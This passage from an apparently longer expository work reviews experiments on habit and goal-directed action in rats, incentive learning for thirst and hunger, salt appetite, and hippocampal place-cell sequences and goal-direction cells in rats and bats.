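Psychologists call an action a *habit* when a stimulus triggers it regardless of its outcome's current value, and contrast it with goal-directed action in the narrow sense. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, call a food pellet used in training *reinforcement* when it strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response, and *reward* when it strengthens the connection between an action and its outcome.

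Practice can apparently turn lever pressing guided by memory of the food into a habit. In 1982 Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 pellets, one for each press, then made the pellets disgusting to half of each group. In a test without food, this treatment reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in those that had earned 500. When the pellets returned, it reduced pressing in both groups, so the heavily trained rats had also acquired the aversion.

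Rats that earn 500 pellets in this way have also pressed 500 times, and either number might matter. Adams therefore trained other rats with one pellet per press for the first 50 pellets and an average of one per nine presses for the next 50. These rats made about 50 + (9 × 50) = 500 presses for only 100 pellets. Devaluation still reduced their pressing if they had trained over two days, but not if they had trained over ten. In a further experiment, some rats received hundreds of free pellets over nine sessions, with no lever available, before they did most of their pressing. Devaluation had no effect on their pressing, even though they had pressed no more than the moderately trained rats. Long exposure to the food therefore seems to contribute to this insensitivity, so repeating the movement is not the whole explanation.

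The rule linking presses to food also matters. On a *ratio schedule*, food follows a certain number of presses. On an *interval schedule*, it follows the first press after a certain time has passed. Suppose a rat doubles its rate from 20 presses a minute to 40. If one press in ten produces a pellet, the rat gets four pellets a minute instead of two. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, the rat gets roughly one a minute at either rate.

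In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats on either a ratio or an interval schedule for two sessions of 30 pellets each. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio groups but not in the interval groups. The researchers matched some groups for the chance that a press would produce a pellet and others for the time between pellets, but neither factor explained the result. Dickinson suggested that a rat treats pressing as a cause of food only while it experiences its rate of pressing and the rate at which it gets food rising and falling together. This could also explain the effect of practice, because a new rat presses unevenly and so can notice the relation, while a practised rat presses at a constant rate and has no variation to learn from.

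*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports results that fit this less well. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food that was available only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions, or about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet, devaluation still reduced pressing, though about 360 pairings can be enough for a habit when pressing can earn food throughout the session. At first, rats earned food in only about half the tones. When the researchers arranged for them to earn at least one pellet in every tone, a habit formed. Rats in both arrangements pressed a lot during the tone and very little outside it, so Dickinson's correlation was present in both. Bouton thinks that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the outcome becomes predictable. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the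 chamber, habits formed even with unpredictable food, and he has no complete explanation for that.

### Failures to find the effect of practice

Some rats remain sensitive to devaluation no matter how much they practise. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats moderately on one response and extensively on another, both for the same food, and also trained them on a third response that earned a different food. When the shared food was devalued, the first two responses fell by about the same amount. One of their later studies suggested that extra training increases sensitivity. Dickinson and his colleagues replied that a rat with several things to do keeps switching between them, and so keeps noticing which action brings which food.

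Young children behave as this reply predicts. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) taught three- and four-year-olds two actions, each of which played a different video clip, and then bored them with one of the clips. Children who had been able to choose between the actions during training chose the action that played the other clip, whereas children who had practised the actions equally often, but only one at a time, chose both about equally.

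The evidence that practice creates habits in adult humans is weak. In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that people who had pressed buttons for snacks for a single day pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with three days of training did not. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five failures to find such an effect of training, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 result. In 2022 Pool and colleagues published a preregistered experiment run jointly by four laboratories, which also showed no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that less stressed participants became more habitual with practice and that highly stressed ones were habitual from the start.

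A few days of button pressing may be too little practice to produce a habit in an adult, and people who have just been fed crisps until they are full may wonder why, which could affect their responses. These possibilities might explain the failures, but they are not evidence for the effect. The safest conclusion is that extended practice often makes a rat's pressing insensitive to devaluation when it has one lever and one food, but nobody has established that practice generally has this effect.

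### What a habit leaves in memory

Bouton defines an action as a behavior that an animal performs with its goal in memory, and a habit as one it performs without that memory. These definitions leave open whether a rat with a habit has forgotten the food or has stopped using its memory of it.

Experiments on the rat's brain favour the second answer. As Nelson recounts, Killcross and Coutureau damaged rats' infralimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, before training. Extended training makes pressing a habit in normal rats, but these rats still pressed less when the food was devalued. Coutureau and Killcross then temporarily inactivated the same region in rats that had already had extended training, and their pressing became sensitive to the food's value again. Inactivating the region could not have taught the rats what the lever earned, so their knowledge of it must have survived the training.

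Milder interventions can have a similar effect. Nelson found that rats with extended training became sensitive to devaluation when he changed the schedule or the size of the reward. Bouton reports that unexpected food or a change of surroundings can do the same, and infers that habit learning inhibits goal-directed control without erasing it. A rat with a habit may therefore have a stored representation of the food that it is not currently using, just as the woman would not use her memory of her keys if she never noticed that she didn't have them.

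### Belief and desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that experiments of this kind could settle when to explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire. In such an explanation, the rat presses because it desires food and believes that pressing causes access to it, which together make pressing reasonable. Their criteria for belief and desire match the two tests of goal-directed action in the narrow sense. An animal meets the criterion for belief if it adjusts when its action stops causing the outcome, and the criterion for desire if it adjusts when the outcome's value changes.

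Outcome devaluation provides the second test, and one way to run the first is an *omission schedule*, on which food comes only if the animal refrains from responding. Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith used a version of the omission schedule in 1998. Rats pressed two levers for pellets, and then sugar water began to arrive about every 30 seconds, except that pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed less on the one that delayed the sugar water. Rats that had earned 360 on each did not distinguish between them. The second group may have had a habit, though an animal with three times as much evidence that a lever produces food might also reasonably take longer to change its mind.

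Many actions that look purposeful fail the first test. Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl moved away when a chick walked toward it and came closer when the chick walked away. The chicks kept walking toward the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson saw such behaviour as a reason not to attribute an animal's approach to food to a belief that approaching will get it the food.

In 1995 the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a belief in isolation, because one can always save the claim that an animal has it by changing some other assumption. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson had paid too little attention to the animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. The chicks, for example, still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. And an animal could have states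 that are about things without reasoning from them to an action, as when a bee has a map of its surroundings or a predator has an image of the prey it is searching for, so an action that fails both tests could still be a sign of such a state.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied that they had never claimed that one experiment could be decisive. A failed test might mean that the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. In their own earlier example, making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard they work for sugar water only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson meant their criteria to be useful in practice. They argued that people readily see purposes even in a sunflower turning toward the sun, so scientists need to specify what would make them give up such explanations.

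They answered the suggestion about the chicks with the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learned that a small lit shape signalled food, and pecked at it. Then the experimenters withheld the food whenever it pecked. Over 40 trials the pecking died out and returned twice, because each time the bird stopped, food followed the light again and revived the pecking. This is a good answer to the idea that occasional success sustains a belief. If the pigeon had believed that pecking caused food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, yet pecking returned after exactly those trials. But the record concerns a bird's tendency to peck at signals for food, and a trained rat's lever pressing can pass the same kind of test.

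Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell whether the bee's map was about anything *for the bee* unless it produced behaviour that made sense given its content. Well-adapted behaviour is not enough, since natural selection can make an automatic response look rational in the animal's usual surroundings, so experimenters have to test the animal in unusual ones. This is sound advice, and researchers follow it when they move an ant that is about to run home. It is less clear why only learned actions such as lever pressing should count as the relevant kind of behaviour.

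The two sides also disagree about whether the definition or the experiments should come first. In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001), Allen compares intentionality with gold. Chemists would have been wrong to define gold by its colour and hardness before they understood atoms, though these properties helped them pick out samples to study. The 1990 criteria can be useful in the same way. If a rat meets both, observers have strong reason to think it knows what its action earns, but an animal that fails them may have a stored target of another kind. Philosophers have since used the criteria more ambitiously in theories of agency.

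### From food to lever, or from lever to food

Even if a rat presses because it remembers the food, there are two ways the memory could work. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, compare them. On an *outcome-response* account, the thought of a goal calls up the action that has produced it before. The rat thinks of pellets, and this leads it to press. On a *response-outcome* account, the rat first considers pressing, this calls up the thought of pellets, and the rat presses if it likes what it has thought of. ("Thought" here need mean no more than the activation of a stored representation.)

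The two accounts differ on why a rat presses less after its pellets have made it ill. On the outcome-response account, the thought of pellets leads straight to pressing. It should do so whether the pellets are delicious or disgusting, so this account needs a further assumption, such as that the rat no longer thinks of pellets or that disgust blocks the action. On the response-outcome account, the rat evaluates the outcome before it presses, so devaluation reduces pressing without further assumptions. However, this account doesn't explain why the rat considers pressing, out of all the things it might do.

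De Wit and Dickinson conclude that both routes exist. The thought of an outcome mainly primes an action, while working from actions to outcomes is particularly important for choosing according to present needs. They combine the two in their *associative-cybernetic model*. The sight of the lever brings pressing to mind, pressing brings pellets to mind, and the current value of the pellets feeds back to encourage the press or hold it back. With enough practice, the sight of the lever can produce the press without this feedback, which would make it a habit. In giving this feedback, the rat checks a remembered outcome against its present likes, rather than subtracting a measured state from a target as a thermostat does.

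A procedure called *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* provides evidence that the memory of an outcome can prompt the action that earned it. A rat first learns that one sound signals sugar water and another signals pellets, with no levers present. It then learns, in silence, that one lever earns sugar water and the other earns pellets. Finally, it hears each sound with both levers available and no food. During each sound, rats typically press more on the lever that earned the food it signals. Before the test, they had never heard the sounds while working a lever, so the sounds can't have become direct triggers for the presses. Each sound prompts the press through a memory of the particular food.

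Sias, Morse and colleagues (2021), in *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval of detailed reward memories*, used this test to find out where in the brain such memories form. They focused on the *basolateral amygdala*, part of a deep brain structure best known for its role in emotional learning. In 11 male rats, cells there became active when a sound began and again when the rat collected the food. In six other rats, which received food only hours later in a different place, the sounds also produced activity, but the response faded over the sessions. The lasting response in the first group was therefore probably due to the connection between the sounds and food.

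The researchers then switched these cells off with light for five seconds each time a rat received food during a sound. The rats still learned to go to the food port when they heard either sound. But in the transfer test, with the cells working normally, the sounds did not steer them toward one lever or the other, although they did steer control rats. Switching off the cells for the same length of time before each sound had no such effect. The nine treated rats had evidently learned that the sounds meant food without learning which food each one meant.

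That result separates two things "remembering the food" could mean. The general memory gives a rat reason to look in the food port, but only the detailed memory is specific enough to give it a reason to prefer one lever to the other.

Sias and colleagues found that to form these detailed memories, the amygdala needs input from the lateral *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes, while the rat is learning. To use the memory later, the rat needs the pathway from the amygdala back to that region. Experiments that disrupted the two pathways in combination indicated that they work in series, with the first storing the memory and the second retrieving it. In 2024 Sias, Wassum and colleagues found that the circuit also includes cells that release dopamine into the basolateral amygdala. These cells are active when a cue and a food occur together, and the rats needed that activity to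 link the cue to the particular food, but not to learn that the cue predicted something good.

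## Whether a rat must learn what relieves thirst

A young rat that is dehydrated for the first time does not look for water. Its body registers the dehydration, and it will swallow water that reaches its mouth, but it apparently has to drink while dehydrated before dehydration makes it seek water. Similarly, thirst does not make adult rats work harder for an unfamiliar drink until they have drunk it while thirsty. An appetite for salt seems to require no such learning.

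The lever-pressing experiments on outcome devaluation used rats that already wanted the food. They showed that a rat can use what it knows about an outcome's value, but they did not show how a need such as thirst gives the outcome that value.

### The first dehydration

Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000), in *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, found that unlike older rats, rats at about the age of weaning did not seek water when they were dehydrated. Yet a rat's body is sensitive to dehydration from very soon after birth.

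To test whether weanlings fail to look for water only because they are immature, the researchers kept some young rats from experiencing dehydration early in life. These rats were slower to develop water-seeking, which suggests that growing older is not enough to produce it. But a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish the behavior. Gosling similarly compared Plato's thirsty baby before and after its first drink.

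A rat that has drunk while dehydrated has experienced both dehydration and water. Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, separated the effects of these experiences. Weanlings that had previously started drinking for themselves while dehydrated took a larger share of their water early in a later test. Earlier experience with dehydration or water alone did not affect how they drank.

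The experienced rats did not drink more in total, however. Suppose two dehydrated rats each drink 4 ml in an hour. The experienced rat might drink 3 ml in the first fifteen minutes and the inexperienced one only 1 ml. The inexperienced rat drinks once it has found the water and started, but dehydration does not make it approach water promptly, as it does an older animal.

Hunger seems to work similarly. Burton and Balleine report a 2002 study by Changizi, McGehee and Hall in which young rats deprived of food did not seek it unless they had previously encountered food while deprived. In a 1964 study by Moll, rats deprived of food for the first time afterward ate much less than they needed to make up the deficit, but they quickly learned to eat more.

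These experiments show that seeking water depends on experience, but not that the rat remembers being relieved. After its single drink, the rat may remember that water ends this discomfort, which is roughly what Plato had in mind. Or it may have learned a habit, in which the internal sensation of dehydration triggers approach to a water spout just as the sight of a lever triggers a habitual press. Myers and Hall call their explanation "associative", which covers both. An experiment could distinguish them by making water distasteful to the rat after that first drink, then testing whether it still approached the spout the next time it was dehydrated.

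### Swallowing comes before seeking

If a rat must drink while dehydrated before it will look for water, something other than a desire for water must cause that first drink. The reflexes for licking, lapping and swallowing can do this. They are present from birth, according to a summary of Hall's research plans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1998).

Epstein (1984), in *The Ontogeny of Neurochemical Systems for Control of Feeding and Drinking*, describes how he and Jim Wirth tested newborn rats away from their mothers. Wirth held each pup at a small "water fountain" that delivered water straight into its mouth, and weighed it to measure how much it drank. Before the test, some pups received an injection of strong salt solution under the skin, which draws water out of the body's cells. Control pups received a solution no saltier than their own body fluids.

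At two days old, the pups given the strong salt injection drank more than the controls. Other thirst signals took effect later. Loss of fluid from the blood increased drinking at four days, and a drug that makes the kidneys release renin, an enzyme involved in thirst, did so at six. Each group had only six pups, but Myers and Hall also report that dehydration increases swallowing in rats as young as two days old. The same bodily signal therefore controls swallowing more than two weeks before it controls seeking.

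Very young rats also swallow quite indiscriminately. Epstein and Susan Ellis found that angiotensin, a hormone that makes adult rats drink water, made very young pups swallow as much milk as water. The pups began to drink more water than milk only at eight days. *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats* reports that six-day-old pups deprived of their mother's milk swallowed less in a test if they had first received an infusion of either milk or salt water. At fifteen days, only milk had this effect. The younger pups' intake evidently reflected a shortage of fluid, so their swallowing did not yet distinguish hunger from thirst. It is hard to argue that anything in such a pup specifies water as its target.

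Newborn rats seem to contradict Iwata's claim that a baby without an appetite would not suck. One-day-old pups with milk already in their stomachs attached to their mother's nipple about as quickly as pups with empty stomachs, though they drank less.

Suckling doesn't teach a rat to seek water, even though the pup spends three weeks swallowing milk, which is mostly water. Part of the reason is that a pup living on milk normally has too much water, so it gets few chances to drink while dehydrated. Epstein also argues that suckling does not develop into adult drinking, because different systems in the brain control them. When he and Ellis injected the chemical norepinephrine into the brains of pups at least ten days old, the pups swallowed more milk through a tube in the mouth but did not take more from their mother's nipple. He compares suckling with the stepping movements a newborn human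 makes when held upright. These disappear within a few months, and the baby then crawls before it walks.

A rat probably first learns something useful about water after weaning, when dry food dehydrates it. It comes across water while exploring, perhaps with older rats, and licks and swallows once the water is in its mouth. The next time it is dehydrated, it looks for water. In this sequence, the rat never needs to want water before learning about it, although human babies may differ from rats.

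Some of the relief from drinking may itself depend on learning. A drink quenches thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied this with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body does not absorb the water. Sham drinking still reduced thirst and the activity of neurons that promote it. The effect was proportional to how much the animal drank and lasted for tens of minutes after drinking stopped. Water had to pass through the mouth to produce the effect, as licking or swallowing alone did not.

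The effect faded after repeated sham drinking. An inborn response to water in the mouth would not necessarily have faded, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the animal has learned to predict its body's condition after it absorbs the water. In terms of the control loop, the animal acts on an estimate of its current state that includes a forecast. A rat drinking while dehydrated for the first time might therefore feel relief more slowly than an experienced one, because it has not yet learned what a mouthful of water will do. Experiments on that first drink would have to confirm this.

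### What a new drink is worth

An adult rat has been thirsty many times and knows that water relieves thirst. It does not automatically know that sugar water does too, even if it has often drunk sugar water when hungry.

Heyes and Dickinson illustrate this with sugar water. Burton and Balleine describe a similar experiment, in which hungry rats learned two actions, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the rats were thirsty instead, they worked harder at the action that earned the solution only if they had first drunk it while thirsty. In incentive learning, as Dickinson and Balleine use the term, a rat therefore learns what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

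A switch from hunger to thirst replaces one need with another, which might confuse a rat for other reasons. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, therefore changed only how thirsty the rats were. Their first two experiments differed in the flavoured drink they used, but followed the same plan:

1. **First tastes.** For six days, the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half of them tried the new drink on the days when they had free water, and the other half on the days when they were thirsty.
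2. **Training.** With water freely available, all the rats learned to press a lever for the drink.
3. **Reminder.** Each rat tried the drink again in the same state as before.
4. **Test.** Half of each group was thirsty and half was not. The lever delivered nothing.

The experiment had four groups of seven rats. Only the rats that were thirsty during the test and had earlier drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more than the others. Thirsty rats that had tried the solution only when they had plenty of water pressed no more than rats that were not thirsty. Having drunk the solution while thirsty did not reliably increase pressing in rats that were not thirsty during the test.

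The design comes close to directly testing the idea that a desire combines a present lack with a memory of its relief. Neither the lack nor the memory was enough by itself. But all of these rats had relieved thirst with water before, so they differed only in what they knew about one particular drink.

The group that pressed most in the test had also pressed fastest at the end of training, 6.2 times a minute against 4.2 to 5.5 in the other groups. That is a concern with so few animals, although the result held after a statistical adjustment for training rates. A third experiment is more convincing because each rat served as its own comparison. The rats tried one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty, and then learned to press a separate lever for each. When later given a choice while thirsty, they favoured the lever for the drink they had tried while thirsty.

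Thirsty rats without the relevant experience probably did not find the drink less rewarding, either. When the lever delivered the drink again, they pressed about as much as the experienced thirsty rats, and more than the rats that were not thirsty. They had lacked information about the drink, which they could get by drinking it.

Incentive learning is also necessary when thirst decreases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay recount a 1992 study in which rats learned to work for a drink while very thirsty. When they later had plenty of water, the rats that had already tried the drink in that state pressed less, but the others kept pressing at the old rate.

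These results count against the theory of Clark Hull, a psychologist of the 1940s, who thought that hunger, thirst and other needs all contribute to a single general drive that energises whatever an animal has learned to do. If so, every thirsty group should have pressed more. Dickinson and Balleine suggest instead that thirst affects the value of the drink, but only once the rat has learned what the drink is worth when it is thirsty. After that, being thirsty again is enough for the rat to recall that value.

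### Tasting a change and storing it

If incentive learning is real, an animal should be able to notice that food has become better or worse without storing this for later use. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018) separated noticing the change from storing it in mice. They changed the mice's hunger rather than their thirst.

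The mice learned to press a left lever, which gave them access to a right lever, and one press on the right lever earned a sugar solution. During training they went without food for only two hours a day. The researchers then increased the time without food to 16 hours for some of the mice and gave them about 30 free portions of the solution over an hour. The next day, they counted presses on the left lever for five minutes while it earned nothing.

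The hungrier mice licked more during the free hour, and the next day they pressed more than they had in training. Mice that had the same increase in hunger but did not get the solution did not press more. It made little difference whether the mice drank in the training chamber or in their home cage, so they had learned about the solution rather than the place.

To find out what this learning requires, Baltz and colleagues weakened activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which rats also need to learn which sound signals which food. They used a virus to give cells there an artificial receptor, so that an injected drug would temporarily make the cells less active. The mice received the drug before the free hour but not before the test.

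Treated mice, much like controls, still licked more when they were hungrier. But the next day, with the region working normally, they pressed no more than they had during training. Some of these mice then had another session in which pressing earned sugar, and they pressed more. They had been capable of pressing more, and needed only to drink the solution while hungrier with the region intact. Across the 47 mice in the experiment, the effect of hunger on pressing differed between treated and control mice by more than chance would readily explain.

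The same treatment also blocked learning that the solution had become worth less. Mice were trained after 16 hours of food deprivation. When deprivation was cut to two hours, control mice licked less and later pressed less. Treated mice also licked less, but kept pressing at about their old rate. This result is somewhat less clear, because treated mice kept at 16 hours also pressed slightly less than they had in training.

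Baltz and colleagues then tested when the region matters. They used light to silence its main output cells for five seconds, starting with a mouse's first lick at each portion. Each mouse's partner received the same pulses at times unrelated to its own drinking. After the mice's hunger was reduced, the partners pressed significantly less, while the decrease in the mice silenced during drinking fell just short of significance. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though six of eight pairs differed in the expected direction. The experiment therefore only suggests that the learning happens during drinking.

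Although licking is an indirect measure of how good something tastes, the drug experiments are good evidence that a mouse can respond to a change in value without storing it. Similarly, dehydration makes young rats swallow more straight away, but increases seeking only after experience. In both cases, the animal can respond appropriately to what is in its mouth without learning, but must learn before it will pursue the same thing from a distance.

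### An appetite for salt

Sodium deficiency is the best evidence that, for some needs, an animal does not have to learn the remedy. A rat that is short of sodium for the first time in its life seeks out and drinks salty water, including solutions it would normally reject as too strong. The rat has never felt salt relieve a deficiency, so it cannot be remembering that relief.

Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that this inherited appetite can act through a learned signal. Rats learned that when one lever slid into the chamber, a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea would enter their mouths. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press any of them. They found the salt disgusting and came to avoid its lever.

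The researchers then gave the rats a salt appetite for the first time and presented the levers again without any salt. The rats approached the salt lever and gnawed at it the first time it reappeared. If a signal's attractiveness depended only on the experiences that had followed it, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted salt in their new condition and liked it.

The rats still needed memory to know that this lever, rather than the third one, had anything to do with salt. But if they had remembered only that something horrible followed, they would have stayed away. They must have remembered something specific about the taste. Sodium deficiency then made that taste attractive, a response the rats had inherited rather than learned.

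Plato's argument left out this kind of alternative. Because it exists, we can't infer from thirst and hunger that every appetite must begin with a memory of being filled. It doesn't show that thirst is inherited in the same way, since the weanlings that ignored water did so even though their bodies registered a need.

### Approaching a signal and choosing an action

*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an online essay on decision-making in the brain, treats the salt result and the incentive-learning results as an apparent contradiction. A new bodily state immediately changed how much the salt lever attracted rats, but it did not change how hard rats worked for a drink until they had drunk it in that state.

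Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a signal for something that would arrive whatever they did, whereas Lopez and Paredes-Olay's rats had to perform an action to obtain the outcome. Burton and Balleine think that a change in bodily need affects these two behaviours differently. On their account, a signal for food or drink is directly connected to the brain systems that register bodily needs, so its attraction changes as soon as the need does. An animal's representation of what its action earns has no such connection. The value of that outcome depends on how the animal felt when it consumed it, so the value changes only after the animal consumes it again in the new state of need.

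The experiments also involved different needs, which could explain the results instead. Perhaps salt is a special case, and rats must learn what relieves every other need. But Burton and Balleine cite evidence that a signal hungry rats had learned to associate with a nutritious liquid could later make them more active when they were thirsty. Thirst can therefore also act immediately through a signal, even though it does not immediately increase the value of an action's outcome.

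Signals can also affect how much an animal presses a lever, which makes the distinction hard to observe. The training chamber is a signal for whatever the animal has received there. Burton and Balleine report that after thirsty rats had drunk salty water, stimuli associated with it increased their performance when they later lacked sodium. An observer who saw a rat press harder in such a chamber might wrongly conclude that it knew the lever earned salt and wanted some. Lopez and Paredes-Olay's experiment with two drinks avoids this mistake because both drinks came in the same chamber. If the surroundings had merely excited the rats, they should have pressed both levers more.

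The difference between signals and actions is not absolute. Baltz and colleagues counted presses on the first lever in their sequence because a general change in hunger affects early actions less directly than actions just before the food. An action performed just before the food arrives may partly be an approach to a signal. According to Burton and Balleine, habits also respond directly to need.

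A rat that presses harder as soon as it becomes hungrier may therefore be responding to a signal or acting from habit rather than pursuing remembered food. A rat that is using its knowledge of the outcome may show no change until it has eaten the food while hungrier. This complicates the definition of goal-directed action as action controlled by the outcome's *present* value, because the value that controls these adult rats' actions is one they learned earlier, when they consumed the outcome in a particular state. That value will be wrong if they have never consumed the outcome in their current state, and they can then remember exactly what an action earns without knowing how much they need it.

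## Hippocampal activity before a rat runs to a remembered place

When a rat pauses before running to a place where it remembers finding food, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in an order that traces a path there. The sequence lasts about a tenth of a second. Some neuroscientists think the rat uses these sequences to plan its route to a goal that is not present. Others think the sequences keep old memories from fading and have little to do with where the rat goes next.

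The cells are in the hippocampus, a structure that humans and other mammals need for remembering places and events. In the lever-pressing experiments, researchers inferred what a rat remembered from how much it pressed. Recording from the hippocampus lets them look for the memory at the moment the rat might be using it.

### Decoding a position

A *place cell* is a hippocampal neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. One cell might fire near a door and another near a window. A single cell fires too irregularly to show where the animal is, but researchers can work out the animal's position from the firing of many cells at once.

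They first measure how fast each cell fires, on average, at every position. They then count the spikes from each cell in a short window of time and calculate which position best explains the counts. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the first cell's average rate at position *x*, *n*₁ the number of times it fired, and τ the length of the window in seconds. The method that Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) used in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* gives each position a score:

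*U*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)ⁿ¹ × *f*₂(*x*)ⁿ² × … × exp(−τ[*f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + …])

The exponential term lowers the score of positions where the cells normally fire a lot. Dividing a position's score by the total for all positions gives the probability that the cells are signalling that position.

Suppose a box has three positions, the door, the centre and the window. Cell A fires 20 times a second at the door and twice a second elsewhere. Cell B does the same for the centre and cell C for the window. The three rates add up to 24 at every position, so the exponential term is the same everywhere and we can ignore it. In a window of 20 milliseconds, A is silent, B fires once and C fires twice. The scores are

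door: 2 × 2² = 8

centre: 20 × 2² = 80

window: 2 × 20² = 800

The probability that the cells are signalling the window is 800 ÷ 888, or about 0.90.

The calculation uses only the spikes, so the decoded position can differ from the rat's actual position. Suppose the rat is sitting still at the door, and in three successive time windows A fires twice, then B twice, then C twice. The decoded positions are the door, the centre and the window, each with a probability of 0.98, so the decoded position crosses the box in 60 milliseconds.

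Researchers call such a sequence *replay* because they first saw it in sleeping rats whose place cells fired in the same order as on an earlier run. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a replay takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas the run takes seconds. Replays usually coincide with *sharp-wave ripples*, brief bursts of electrical waves in the hippocampus at 150 to 250 cycles a second. The name "replay" is slightly misleading, since some of these sequences trace shortcuts the animal has never taken.

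### A chocolate well that moved every day

Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from four rats in an arena two metres square, with 36 identical wells in the floor. A rat first had to search for chocolate milk in a randomly chosen well. After drinking there, it could get more from a "home" well, and then it had to search again. Nothing visible or audible indicated which well was full. The home well stayed the same throughout a session but changed each day.

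The rats reached the home well faster and by shorter paths than they reached the random wells, so they were remembering it rather than detecting the milk. The random wells did not repeat during the first 19 trials of each day, so every trip home was a new combination of start and destination, and the rat could not repeat an earlier run.

Over two days with each rat, the researchers recorded 103 to 250 active cells at a time and found 2,028 sequences that traced a path while the rat was still. The sequences lasted 104 milliseconds on average, and their paths were 40 centimetres to two metres long. When the rat was away from home, the sequences were more likely to end at the home well than anywhere else. Time spent at the well did not explain this, since places where the rat had spent longer did not show the same effect. Nor did the sequences favour every well that had just supplied chocolate.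 When the rat was at home, they rarely represented the random well it had come from, which was never the right place to go next.

To compare these sequences with the rat's movements, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles of increasing size around the rat's position. For each circle, they measured the angle, from the rat's position, between the points where the decoded path and the rat's actual path crossed it. For sequences that occurred while the rat was away from home, these angles clustered around zero for the path it was about to take and were more spread out for the path by which it had arrived. The rats were not especially likely to be facing home at the time, so the cells were not just signalling whatever lay ahead of the rat.

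These sequences meet part of the requirement for a stored target. They were specific to the home well when the rat could not sense which well was home, and they changed when the home well moved. But a sequence that lasts a tenth of a second cannot store the location between trips. Something longer-lasting must allow the hippocampus to produce the sequence again, as with the fly's goal signal.

*The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes the relation between the hippocampal sequence and the run that followed as "far from deterministic". Some rats took a different path to the same endpoint, some followed the decoded path for a while and then left it, and a few runs never overlapped with the decoded path. Even a perfect match would not show that the sequence guided the run, because a decision made elsewhere in the brain could have produced both.

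### Activity that runs ahead of a moving animal

Place cells also fire in sequences while a rat is moving or hesitating at a junction, within the cycles of a slower rhythm called *theta*. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat reached a choice point, the decoded position swept along the paths ahead. The rat might have been evaluating its options, but on a maze with only a few paths it is hard to distinguish checking each option from planning a route. Wikenheiser and Redish later connected these sequences with where a rat was heading in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (2015).

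A sweep does not guarantee that the rat will choose correctly. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* studied rats as they learned where the reward was in each set of trials. The sequences represented more of the path ahead as the trials went on, and this increase was similar whether the rat chose correctly or not.

Hippocampal activity that predicts a rat's destination may represent only the route there. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* used a maze in which two central routes led to the same goal. Place cell activity in the start box predicted which route a rat would take, and so where it would end up. If the cells had represented the goal, their activity before the two central routes should have been similar, but it was not. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* addresses this problem,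 noting that earlier studies mostly used a fixed goal or gave each goal its own path. It reports that hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before an animal set off distinguished between upcoming destinations.

### Cells for a goal behind a curtain

Some hippocampal cells in bats signal the direction of a goal more explicitly. Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, trained Egyptian fruit bats to fly around a large room and land at a single site, where they could eat and rest. Of the 309 cells they recorded in three bats, 58 changed their firing with the angle between the bat's heading and the direction of the landing site. One cell might fire most when the site was straight ahead, and another when it was off to one side. In a further analysis, 49 of the 309 cells responded to how much of the flight path remained,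 so the hippocampus had information about both direction and distance.

To find out whether the bats were sensing the site or remembering it, Sarel and colleagues hid it behind a curtain that blocked sight, smell and echolocation. They analysed only the periods when the bat could not see the site. In two bats, 43 of 158 cells responded to the site's direction, and responded more sharply to it than to the direction of the curtain's edges. They then moved the site to the middle of the room, and 27 of the 43 cells stopped responding to the direction of the old location. In a few others the response faded over 10 to 15 minutes, possibly because the bats still remembered where the site had been.

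No signal from the site reached the bat through the curtain, which is good evidence that these cells can use a remembered location. Unlike the fly's FC2 neurons, the bat's cells signal the goal's direction relative to the animal's own heading, so they resemble the error in a feedback loop more than the reference value. Sarel and colleagues suggest that a bat could use this error to correct its course after a detour, but they did not test this by interfering with the cells.

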